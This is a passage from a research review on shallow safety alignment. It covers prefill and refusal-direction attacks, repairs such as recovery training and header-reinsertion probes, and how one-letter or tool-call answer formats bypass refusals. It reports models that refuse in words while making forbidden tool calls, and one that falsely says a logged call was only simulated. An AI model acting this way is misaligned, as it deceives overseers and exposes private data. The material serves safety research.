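These counts are hard to interpret because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the base model must favour some tokens more whenever the two models differ. The paper's intervention is better evidence. Penalising tokens the base model favours more during generation reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate after four prefilled harmful tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. This shows that the remaining differences between the models contain useful information about safety, but it does not show that late position weakened the training.

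### Training rarely sees an answer go wrong

Both accounts concern the size of the signal from the tokens in the training data. Qi and colleagues point to what the data leave out. Fine-tuning examples rarely begin to help a burglar and then refuse mid-sentence. In an ordinary refusal, the late tokens all follow a refusal opening, so even a strong signal from them would teach the model only how to continue a refusal it has already begun.

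Reinforcement learning could in principle fill this gap, because it scores the model's own answers, including bad ones. But the model has to produce a bad answer before it can lose any reward for it. If an answer consists of an opening $c$ and a continuation $y$, and $R$ is the reward for the whole, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \sum_{y} p(y \mid x, c)\, R(c, y)$$

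The training signal for how to continue after a harmful opening $c$ is weighted by $p(c \mid x)$, the probability that the model produces that opening in response to prompt $x$. Once training has made the model nearly always begin with "I cannot", that weight is close to zero. If a harmful opening has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 100,000 sampled answers contain about ten of them, so the model has almost no cases from which to learn what to do next.

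*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives a related limit from the training signal at each position, which equals the covariance between the harm expected from the answer so far and the gradient of the next token's log-probability. Once an answer's harmfulness is settled, the next token cannot change the expected harm, so the signal is zero. On this account, sampling more answers with harmful openings would not help if the scoring already treats them as harmful whatever follows.

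Preference data may also concentrate training on the opening. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a different group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that the features separating preferred from rejected answers often lie in the early tokens. If the first sentence is enough to predict annotators' choices, the reward model can fit those choices while learning little about the rest of the answer.

### Recovery examples

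The repair that Qi and colleagues tried follows from their diagnosis: put the missing cases into the training data. Each *recovery example* combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and training raises the probability that it continues with the refusal:

$$\min_\theta \; -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;-\; (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

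The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$, so that the model keeps its ordinary behaviour. In half the safety examples $k$ is 0, which gives a normal refusal. In the other half $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100, and the text switches abruptly to a refusal. For example, a list of tools might turn into "I cannot fulfill your request" after the first item. Qi and colleagues used 256 such triplets and set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

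They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already gone through its normal safety training. Attacks that prefilled 5 to 40 tokens had succeeded 42.1% to 57.0% of the time, and afterward they succeeded 2.8% to 4.5% of the time. The model also diverged more from its base version at later tokens. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

This result helps decide between the explanations, because they make different predictions about a token that is both late and unexpected, such as "I" after fifty tokens of burglary advice. If late positions were intrinsically hard to train, a few hundred examples should have little effect on such a token. But it should produce a strong training signal if the problem is that late tokens are usually predictable, since its probability $p$ is near 0 and $1 - p$ is near 1. The large effect of 256 triplets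 favours the second explanation, and also Qi and colleagues' point about missing data. Position may still matter somewhat, since the experiment did not compare equally unexpected tokens at different positions.

The trained behaviour does not carry over well to harmful text that appears later in an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in a similar way, always with 50 harmful tokens at the start of the answer, then tested it with harmful text of different lengths and in different positions. With 25 to 100 harmful tokens at the start, between 3.8% and 20.9% of answers failed to return to a refusal. When the harmful text appeared later, between 18.4% and 34.3% failed. Training with harmful text at varied positions reduced these later failures to between 2.7% and 5.9%. The scoring was crude, because it counted any continuation without a stock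 refusal phrase in its next 50 tokens as a failure, but it was the same for all versions of the model.

Longer harmful beginnings are harder still to recover from. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on responses that began with 500 harmful tokens, five times the longest beginning in Qi and colleagues' recipe. The model refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary chat version refused in at most 1.3%. Further training on harmless instructions also undid much of the repair, reducing refusals after a 100-token harmful beginning from 90% to 10% in only 50 steps.

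### A refusal at every position

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) reached a similar diagnosis in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, a month after Qi and colleagues. They found that 99.5% of refusals from two Llama 3 chat models contained the refusal words within the first five tokens. They argue that a model trained this way has to decide whether to refuse from the request alone, even though the answer might have made the harm clearer, and that it never learns to stop once it has started answering.

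Their method, *Decoupled Refusal Training*, has two parts. The first resembles recovery training: the model sees a harmful beginning of random length and learns to follow it with a refusal. The second goes through the entire harmful answer $h$ and, at every position, trains the model to give the word "sorry" as the next token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log p_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})\right]$$

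A 200-token harmful answer thus gives the model 200 chances to learn the switch instead of one. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B this way, starting from the base model, and tested it with several kinds of adversarial prompt and two methods that require control of the model. Human raters judged the answers.

| Safety training | Attack success, adversarial prompts | Attack success, with control of the model |
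| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | 66.1% | 85.3% |
| With harmful beginnings | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| With both | 11.8% | 3.0% |

Training with harmful beginnings alone protected much less against adversarial prompts than training with "sorry" at every position. Across all the tests, attack success was 8.8% with the full method and 70.6% with ordinary refusal training on twice as many safety examples as the table's first row. The average helpfulness score barely changed, from 81.9 to 81.4.

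Including harmful answers in the training data does not by itself explain the gain. When Yuan, Jiao and colleagues trained with DPO on the same data, using the harmful answers as the rejected responses, attack success still averaged about 61%. This fits the claim that DPO has little effect on the late tokens of a harmful answer, although the experiment did not measure gradients.

Training "sorry" at every position led the model to refuse later. After ordinary training, over 80% of the refusals that contained "sorry" had it at the beginning. With the new method, that share fell to about half, and in 22.3% of responses the word came after the thirtieth token. When a refusal comes late, the user has already received the text before it. On one set of role-play prompts, the new method defended against 79 requests that ordinary training had failed to stop, but in 41 of those the model began to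 write harmful content before it broke off.

### Longer refusals that give reasons

Another approach is to change the refusal so that it depends less on its stock opening. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, then explicitly refuse, then give an ethical reason. For the burglar, the answer might explain what burglary is, then decline, then describe the harm to the neighbour. They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 harmful prompts with such answers, along with 5,711 ordinary examples.

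Abu Shairah and colleagues wanted to protect against people who edit a model's weights. Earlier work had found that removing a model's *refusal direction*, a direction in its activations associated with refusing, disables most refusals. They suspected that short, uniform refusals make this possible by concentrating the behaviour in one direction. With that direction removed, the ordinary versions of their three models refused 14% to 21% of harmful requests, while the versions trained on extended refusals still refused 91% to 97%.

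Removing the direction also did more damage to the extended-refusal models' other abilities. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and only 89% of its answers stayed coherent. The ordinary Llama model lost less than a point and remained fully coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the model's general processing. The refusals are harder to remove, but the experiment examined where refusal is located in the activations and did not test whether the model would recover from a harmful beginning.

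The content of the reasons also affects over-refusal. Kim and Kim, whose models learned to refuse without stock phrases, compared explanations that named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") with generic ones ("this kind of behavior is illegal"). With specific explanations, Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% and 72% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions on two benchmarks, compared with 66% and 60% with generic ones. It also fulfilled slightly more harmful requests with specific explanations, 4% and 5% compared with 3% and 2%. The model can learn a generic reason much as it learns a stock apology, because the reason could follow almost any harmful request, but a specific reason requires it to connect its answer to the request.

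### Starting the answer again

*Any-Depth Alignment* uses the model's tendency to refuse at the start of an answer, without changing its weights. Chat software marks the start of the model's turn with a few special tokens, called the *assistant header*. In safety training, the refusal comes directly after this header, so the model learns to refuse there. The method inserts the header again partway through an answer, which creates another point where the model can refuse.

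The method has two versions. In the first, software pauses the answer at intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, and copies the text so far. It adds the header to the copy and has the model generate up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and stops the original answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues. In the second version, the software runs the model over the added header without generating extra text, and a linear probe classifies the answer as harmful or harmless from the activations there.

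With 500 harmful tokens in place, the first version raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, and the probe detected at least 99.7% of harmful answers on each of the four test sets. The first version also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, which refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 harmful tokens. Once the header was back in place, Claude refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. On harmless questions designed to look harmful, the false alarm rate with Gemma was 0.4% for the probe and 6.2% for the first version.

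These results suggest that the model still represents the harm in an answer while continuing it. Probes at the inserted header were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, and consistently better than probes at the last token of the answer. After 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the header probe for Gemma still flagged over 99% of answers with 100 harmful tokens. Under the same conditions, recovery training lost most of its effect within 50 steps.

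The method has practical limits. The user may see some harmful text before the first check, and the probe needs access to activations, which many hosted services do not provide. Whoever runs the model can also switch the checks off.

### Answers with no later tokens

Most of these repairs, including the staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, act on what the model writes after its answer has begun. That training made unsafe tokens much rarer at positions 20 to 100. The burglar's multiple-choice question has a one-token answer, so there is no harmful beginning $h_{\le k}$ to recover from and no later position where the model could refuse. These repairs could therefore make a model's alignment perfectly deep in conversation without stopping it from answering "B".

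Some of the repairs do train the first token. Half of Qi and colleagues' safety examples have $k = 0$, and Decoupled Refusal Training includes "sorry" as a target at the first position. But these targets are refusal words, which can't appear in an answer restricted to letters. By the derivatives given earlier, a training step towards "I" lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. If A is twice as likely as B, its logit falls twice as far. The step therefore slightly narrows the gap between the letters' logits, regardless of which letter names the most useful tool for a burglar. In a real network the logits do not move independently, so training may also happen to lower the logits of the harmful letters, but the target does not ensure this.

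The check from *Any-Depth Alignment* could run after the letter, before the software passes it on. The paper proposes something similar for models that operate tools, with the header inserted just before an action. The check could withhold the "B" but could not make the model choose a better answer. It might also be less accurate than with long answers. In the paper's analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt and separated as the answer grew. However, many of those prompts disguised their purpose, and a burglar who states his plan openly may be easier to detect.

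Training could instead act on the answer token itself. The gradient explanation gives no reason to expect difficulty here, because the first position receives a strong signal and is the whole answer. The training target must be an answer that the format permits. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) adds the option "E. I refuse to answer" to the prompt, and developers could train models to choose such an option.

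Suppose an unrestricted model gives "I" a probability of 89%, the four tools 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, and E, the refusal option, 0.1%. If software then permits only the five letters, E rises to about 1%, so the model will nearly always name a tool even though it would have refused in prose. Training towards E would start with a derivative of 0.999, almost the largest possible. Without a refusal option, developers could train the model to prefer the least useful tool, but no letter is a safe target if all four tools would open the door.

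The other possibility is to let the model write something before the letter. The letter then depends on that text as well as on the prompt, and the repairs for later positions can apply again, since there are later tokens. If the model has just written that the user plans to rob his neighbour, E may become much more likely. *ShallowDefend*, which has the model assess a request before replying, offers some evidence that such text can affect the reply. Overwriting the decision at the end of the assessment made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. But the replies in that experiment were prose, so the model could still refuse in words.

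## What happens when the answer must be a letter, a label or a number

Suppose the burglar offers the model only two tools, A and B. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to "I", the first token of its refusal, 0.004 to "A" and 0.001 to "B", and the remaining 0.095 goes to other words. A mask that permits only the two letters rescales their probabilities:

$$q(\text{A}) = \frac{0.004}{0.005} = 0.8, \qquad q(\text{B}) = \frac{0.001}{0.005} = 0.2$$

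Someone who sees only the output would think the model was fairly confident in A, but without the mask it would have begun its answer with either letter only about once in 200 attempts.

The mask discards the preference for refusing but keeps the ratio between the letters, here 4 to 1. One way to test whether that ratio carries information about safety is to offer the model the same choice for a harmless purpose, such as a homeowner who has locked himself out and asks which tool would open his back door. If the model gives A a probability of 0.72 and B 0.18, the ratio is again 4 to 1, and the burglar's purpose made no difference to the choice of tool. If it gives 0.855 and 0.045, the ratio is 19 to 1, so the burglar's purpose moved the model towards the worse tool. That would be weak protection, since the burglar still gets the better tool 80% of the time.

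A letter can also gain probability for reasons unrelated to the answer it stands for. In *My Answer is C* (2024), a sample answer of "C" in the prompt made C the most probable letter on about 85% of questions, although the written answers were spread more evenly. An experimenter should therefore repeat the burglar's question with the letters swapped before interpreting the ratio.

Some tests of language models record whichever permitted answer has the highest probability at the first position of the response, without generating any text. For one-token answers, this has the same effect as masking every other token. *My Answer is C* found that this method disagreed with Llama-2-7B-Chat's written answer on 51.4% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

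*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) gives an extreme case unrelated to refusal. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked Qwen3-4B for one of five numbers. The model's most likely next token was the letter A. The five numbers together had a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$, but software that compares only the numbers would report one of them as the most likely answer. The mask causes a divergence of $\log(1/0.005)$, or about 5.3, for the burglar's two letters and about 26 for these five numbers. Evaluators can catch both cases by recording the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling it.

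Numeric answers can also be ambiguous. If the burglar wants each tool scored from 0 to 10, a reader can't tell from the output whether a zero is the model's honest estimate or the closest it can get to refusing.

### Telling the model to reply with a letter

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested how often models refuse when told to reply with one letter. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions that measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. For an open-ended version, they removed the options and reworded the questions that depended on them. They gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with Qwen's reasoning switched off.

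In the open-ended version, Llama refused in about 10% of its responses and Qwen in about 1%. The refusals clustered on certain questions, some of which Llama refused in most of its ten attempts. In the lettered version, the researchers took the most likely next token from the whole vocabulary and counted a refusal whenever that token was not one of the four letters. Refusals almost disappeared, even on the questions that Llama usually refused in prose.

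The models' letter choices were also about as accurate on those questions as on questions they never refused. A model that was holding back would have picked more wrong answers on the questions it preferred to refuse. So in this test, the relative probabilities of the letters seem to have reflected knowledge of the subject and little or no caution.

The two versions differ in more than length, since only one shows the options. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore took 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in prose and answered correctly by letter, kept each question and its options fixed, and varied the instructions around them. As a stand-in for refusal, they used the probability that the next token was "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's open-ended refusals and 1.7% of its other responses. This probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question, the options and the cue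 "Answer:". A sentence explaining that the question was multiple-choice left it between about 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to give only the letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three different wordings of the instruction had much the same effect, as did moving it between the system prompt and the user's message.

This is close to a direct test of answer length, because the request and the options stay the same. But the instruction restricts which answers are acceptable as well as their length, and none of the acceptable answers is a refusal. An instruction such as "reply in one word" would have allowed "No".

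*When Choices Become Risks*, which found across 14 models that limits on the form of an answer can weaken refusals, points to a different cause in GPT-4o. Asking that model for its choice without an explanation lowered its rate of unsafe answers only from 31.0% to 30.0%, whereas removing the options lowered it to 8.7%. The comparison is hard to interpret because the scoring ignored answers that were only a letter, so the 30.0% must come from answers that included more than the prompt asked for. Unlike the Llama experiment, this one also did not isolate the effect of telling the model to choose, because the baseline prompt already included that instruction.

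### How the letter displaces the refusal

Epifantsev and colleagues also looked inside the models with a *tuned lens*, which translates each layer's activations into the next-token probabilities that the model appears to be heading towards. For open-ended questions that Llama tended to refuse, the probability of "I" grew gradually from about layer 11. In the lettered version, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, while that of "I" stayed near zero. The rise looked the same whether or not Llama would have refused the question in prose.

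The activations follow a similar pattern. The researchers measured their cosine similarity to Llama's refusal direction, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At layer 11, questions that Llama mostly refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in the open version and 0.035 to 0.038 in the lettered one. Harmless control questions scored about 0.03. Removing the refusal direction hardly changed the probability of the correct letter, which is further evidence that the choice of letter did not depend on the tendency to refuse.

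To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I", which often begins a refusal, rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. The direction of the change supports the idea that letter answers compete with refusal, but the increase is small next to the 0.5 that Llama shows without the letter instruction. In Qwen, refusal did not return at all. Both models have 8 billion parameters, and a much larger model may not rely on the same layers or heads.

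Pressing for an answer can also reduce refusals of harmless requests. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied models that wrongly refuse harmless tasks, including labelling how offensive a text is. Models refused more when the prompt did not insist on an answer. In the offensiveness task, refusal rates reached 74% for Llama-2-13B and 55% for Llama-3-8B. The pattern was weaker for politeness labelling and almost absent when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. A strict format can therefore remove mistaken refusals along with justified ones. If a researcher tests only harmful requests, a general drop in refusals will look like a safety failure.

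### Picking the safer answer is a different test

Safety benchmarks often use letters in another way, offering at least one acceptable answer and checking whether the model picks it. *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reported that models did worse on such tests than on open-ended questions. On published test sets, the average safety score was 94.94% for open-ended questions and 78.3% for multiple choice. Those averages come from different sets of questions, so some of the gap could be due to the questions rather than the format.

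The researchers therefore wrote their own matched pairs, giving each open question a multiple-choice counterpart with safe and unsafe answers. The 14 models they tested averaged about 95% on the open versions and 51% on the multiple-choice versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no gap (100% and 96%), while Baichuan2-13B scored 100% and 45%. As a control, the researchers used science questions in both formats. The models averaged 81.5% on the open versions and 76.2% on the multiple-choice versions, so they could generally handle multiple choice.

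However, a model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose correctly each time the researchers rearranged the options. They describe this rule for the safety questions but not for the science ones. With two options shown in both orders, a model that guessed randomly would pass 25% of questions, and one that always chose the first option would pass none. Part of the gap may therefore come from models favoring certain positions.

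In the same paper, Wang, Teng and colleagues also fine-tuned two weak models on the safe answers, written as replies to the open questions. Both then scored 100% on the open questions. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, ChatGLM2-6B improved from 17% to 29% and MOSS fell from 11% to 7%. Learning what to write barely affected which letter the models picked. That fits the earlier argument that raising the probability of a prose answer need not change the odds between letters.

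A refusal test measures how likely the model is to decline out of everything it could write, whereas a choice test compares the options only with one another, so these scores are not refusal rates. The model in the masking example gives 0.90 to a refusal, 0.004 to A and 0.001 to B. It does well on a refusal test but fails a choice test if A is the unsafe option. Conversely, a model with no training in refusal might reliably recognise the more ethical of two statements about burglary and still write a burglar's guide on request. A choice test with a safe option never requires the model to reject the task, and if the model did reject it, the scoring software would have no letter to extract.

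More recent models also score differently in the two formats. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, first posted March 2026) gave 220 matched items to five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers, pooled across the models and two ways of running them.

| What the items test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
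| --- | --- | --- |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Facts about AI systems | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Models looked safer in the open format on all three safety benchmarks, but they answered more knowledge questions correctly when they could see the options. The size of the gap depended on the model. On agreement with the user, GPT-5.2's score rose from 57.1% in multiple choice to 60.0% in the open format, while Opus 4.6's rose from 42.1% to 75.0%. GPT-5.2 therefore ranked first in multiple choice and Opus 4.6 ranked first in the open format.

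Gringras attributes these gaps to measurement rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and compared them with a key, while a language model judged the open ones. In BBQ, the right answer to 32 of the 60 items was "the passage does not say", and a judge might accept vague prose there. But the gap was larger on the other 28 items (91.1% versus 99.3%), so vagueness does not account for it. None of the five benchmarks tests whether a model refuses a harmful request. The results show that format affects safety scores in general, but not how the same models would respond to the burglar's question.

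### How much harm one letter does

Answering with a letter may sometimes be right. A page of burglary instructions gives a novice a plan, while "B" only picks out one of four tools he already knows about, which is at most two bits of information. OpenAI's newer training for GPT-5, which rewards a model according to the safety of its answer, could reasonably allow a small amount of help that it would not allow at length. The WMDP questions are an even milder case, since they read like exam questions and state no bad purpose. Llama was not clearly wrong to answer them by letter, and some of its refusals in prose may have been excessive.

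The strength of this objection depends on the options. The letter is worth very little if all four tools would open the door in about the same time, but it supplies the missing piece of the plan if only one of them works. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a standard benchmark of harmful requests, makes a related point about what a model adds to a search engine. General instructions for many crimes are easy to find online, but it is much harder to look up which of several methods available to the user would be easiest to carry out undetected.

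Some formats leave room for more text, and reduced harm cannot excuse answers that contain much more than a choice. *When Choices Become Risks* used a second, stricter measure that counted only answers with concrete steps or other substantial help. Averaged across models, the rate of such answers rose from about 5% for open questions to more than 50% under the format with the highest rate, in both Chinese and English.

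The way judges score answers creates the opposite problem. The instructions for HarmBench's judge include the rule "Vague or very short instances do not count." This is sensible for open questions, where a model might write "Sure, here is how" and then nothing useful. But under this rule, the judge would score "B" as a safe answer to the burglar's question whether or not the model was willing to help. An attack success rate near zero could then mean that the model refused, or that it complied every time in a form too short to count. The rule is still in use. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026), a study of safety filters, used the same judge.

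Judging a letter by itself thus mixes up willingness and harm. An evaluator can separate them by expanding the letter into the statement it stands for, such as "the fastest of these tools is the crowbar". One score can then record whether the model did what the burglar asked, and another how much the statement would help him. The reduced-harm objection is about the second score. A model could comply with the request but give the burglar little help, which would be reassuring about a single question but less so about a system that answers thousands of them.

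The limit on output length can distort scores even when answers are long. When Mazeika and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, changing the number of tokens a model could generate changed the measured attack success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens and introduced a judge that is less sensitive to it. Studies that use different limits may therefore report different success rates for models that behave identically.

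### Varying the length itself

*Diffusion language models* let experimenters set answer length directly. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, rather than writing from left to right. Experimenters choose the number of blanks in advance, so they can hold the model to 64 or 512 tokens without instructing it to be brief.

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a paper on safety training for diffusion language models, measured how often adversarial prompts succeeded at several answer lengths. In LLaDA-1.5, an ordinary chat model of this kind, attack success fell steadily as answers got shorter, the opposite of what we would expect if short answers were dangerous in themselves. This pattern did not hold after further training. A version trained on refusals had a high attack success rate at 256 tokens, above that of the original model, and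 attacks on a version trained only on safe conversations succeeded more often at 64 tokens than at 128 or 256. The paper's own method trains the model to put an end-of-text token wherever harmful content would go, and it kept the rate low at every length.

All of these lengths leave room for a refusal, since "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" fits easily into 64 tokens. The experiment therefore changed the length without removing the option to refuse, which makes it a useful contrast with the lettered questions. The steady fall in the ordinary model could partly be due to scoring, because a 64-token guide contains less for a judge to object to.

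Jeung and colleagues also compared the chat models with their base model, using the same divergence measure as Qi and colleagues. The difference was largest in the first few steps and then shrank quickly, even when the models filled in the blanks at random or started with those they were most confident about. Shallow alignment in these models therefore appears to concern the earliest choices, wherever they fall in the answer.

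The Llama experiment and the diffusion experiment leave a gap between them. One made the answer very short and excluded refusals from the permitted answers, and the other shortened the answer while still allowing them. To separate the two influences, an experimenter would cross them on the same harmful requests. Let $H(\ell, o)$ be the share of requests the model fulfils when the answer has length $\ell$ and the refusal option is present or absent. Then

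$$\text{effect of length} = H(\text{short}, \text{present}) - H(\text{long}, \text{present})$$

$$\text{effect of losing the option} = H(\text{short}, \text{absent}) - H(\text{short}, \text{present})$$

Suppose a model fulfils 10% of requests in long answers with a refusal option, 15% in one-letter answers that include a letter for declining, and 80% in one-letter answers without it. Shortening the answer would then add 5 percentage points, and removing the refusal option would add another 65. A fourth condition, a long form with only number fields, would test whether removing the option has as large an effect on long answers.

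In the conditions without a refusal option, if software enforces the format and every permitted answer helps the burglar, $H$ will be 100% whatever the model does. The experimenter could instead ask for the format without enforcing it, and measure how often the model breaks it to refuse. Or the experimenter could enforce the format and measure how the odds between the letters shift when a homeowner asks the same question.

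Each request would also need versions that call for other common short answers. The burglar might ask for a yes or no on whether a tool would open the door, a score for each tool, or a label such as "easy" or "hard" for each lock. Harmless versions of these requests would show whether a format makes the model more likely to decline harmful requests in particular or requests of any kind. A letter that means "I decline" would still confound the comparison, because it reminds the model that declining is allowed. The long-answer condition with a refusal option should therefore include a sentence telling the model that it may refuse.

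## What happens when the answer is a tool call

Suppose the burglar can use an assistant that controls his neighbour's smart lock. He asks it to let him in, and the model outputs something like `unlock_door(house="14 Mill Lane", door="back")`. The software around the model reads this line and opens the door. A tool call takes effect as soon as the software runs it, whereas a page of burglary advice has no effect until somebody acts on it. The call also need not contain a sentence in which the model could apologise.

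Tool calls help separate the effect of format from the effect of length. A call can run to hundreds of tokens if it contains an email or a program, and the usual set-up doesn't limit how much the model writes before or after it. The model can also decline by replying in prose and making no call. If it uses a tool to open a door that it would have refused to help open in chat, the reason can't be that it had to answer briefly or had no way to refuse.

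Developers can require a model to call a tool. In 2025, Anthropic's developer documentation page *Choosing a model* described settings that did this with Claude. The software prefilled the start of the answer, so Claude wrote no text before the call, even if the prompt asked for some. Most experiments on refusal and tools let the model decide whether to call one.

### Refusing in words while making the call

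A model can refuse a request in words and carry it out through a tool call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for such cases in six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. They gave each model four or five mock tools and a job in one of six regulated fields, such as assistant at a law firm or a school. Some requests for forbidden data were plain, while others included a claim of special authority or an emergency.

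Each request was run separately under three system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to the model. The neutral prompt described the job. The safety prompt added instructions to check whether each action was authorised and to explain any refusal, and the third prompt encouraged tool use. With repetitions and harmless control requests, this gave 17,420 usable runs in February 2026. Calls were classified as forbidden or not by fixed rules, which also flagged 3.8% of the control runs, most of them from DeepSeek.

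Cartagena and Teixeira counted a run as a "GAP" case if the model made a forbidden call but its final message refused the request and revealed none of the planted personal data. Even under the safety prompt, they found 219 such cases in roughly 4,500 runs with harmful requests, or about 5%, with some in every model. Among the runs in which the model refused in words, the share of GAP cases ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%.

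Some of these calls may have been exploratory. The final message comes after the tool has returned its data, so a model might look up a record, find that it is private, and decline to share it. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that 76% of the 219 cases involved a single forbidden call, which they consider hard to attribute to exploration. This argument is weak, since exploration would look like one lookup followed by a refusal. Their better argument is that the query has already reached the data source by the time the model refuses. That answers the objection for a call that opens a door or transfers money, but less clearly for a lookup whose result nobody sees.

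The safety prompt helped all six models, mainly by making them use tools less. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs under the neutral prompt and 73% under the safety prompt, while its share of runs with no calls at all rose from 22% to 67%. Among its runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden one rose only from 11% to 15%. Claude avoided forbidden calls most often under the neutral prompt, in 80% of runs, but it made no calls at all in 74%. Making no call is a good way to refuse a forbidden request, but when these models did use their tools on such requests, they seem to have rarely found a safe way to do it.

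One of Claude's reasoning traces suggests a possible reason a model might be less careful with a tool call than with an answer. Claude identified the prompt as an attempt at manipulation and resolved to respect access controls. It then reasoned that the tools' own controls could determine whether the user had permission, and requested four secret credentials. Separate software did block the calls in that run.

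### Comparing chat with tool use

A model might refuse a request in chat but carry it out without any objection once it has tools. Such a run would not count as a GAP case, because the model never refuses in it. *Conditioned divergence* does capture this. It is the share of harmful requests refused in chat for which the same model makes an unsafe call when tools are available. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, define it as

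$$\Delta_m = \frac{|\{t \in \mathcal{T}_R : \text{unsafe}_m(t)\}|}{|\mathcal{T}_R|}$$

where $\mathcal{T}_R$ is the set of harmful requests that the model refused in chat, and $\text{unsafe}_m(t)$ is true if the matching run in tool condition $m$ contained an unsafe call. Requests that the model did not refuse in chat do not enter the calculation.

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts form matched triples: a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure or role-play. Half of the triples, 384 for each model, are harmful. Twenty fixed checks, one per tool, flagged calls that, for example, requested protected data or left out a required authorisation. The checks flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs with tools.

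Of the five models, Qwen3-14B had the widest gap. It refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call for 51.9% of those, or about 150. It made unsafe calls for about 209 requests in total, so the other 59 came from the 95 it had not refused in chat, a rate of 62%. Qwen's refusal of a request in chat therefore only weakly predicts whether it would carry out that request with tools. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other models.

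| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A chat refusal was more informative for Llama and Gemma, whose rate of unsafe calls was about half as high after a refusal. Command R's figures are low because it called a tool for just 11% of harmful requests, and every call was unsafe.

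Added pressure raised divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other three models. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced divergence in every model compared with a neutral prompt. It fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama and from 63% to 39% in Qwen, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral.

Some of the unsafe calls are odd. One prompt asked Gemma to pull a patient's record quietly, without an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not, asked for the patient's number, and in the same reply called for record 12345, including protected data. In another case it wrote that it had only simulated a call, although the software had logged a real one. Gemma may have written these calls as worked examples, but in this set-up writing a call is enough to make it happen. That would be a different failure from agreeing to help,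 though the record would be disclosed either way.
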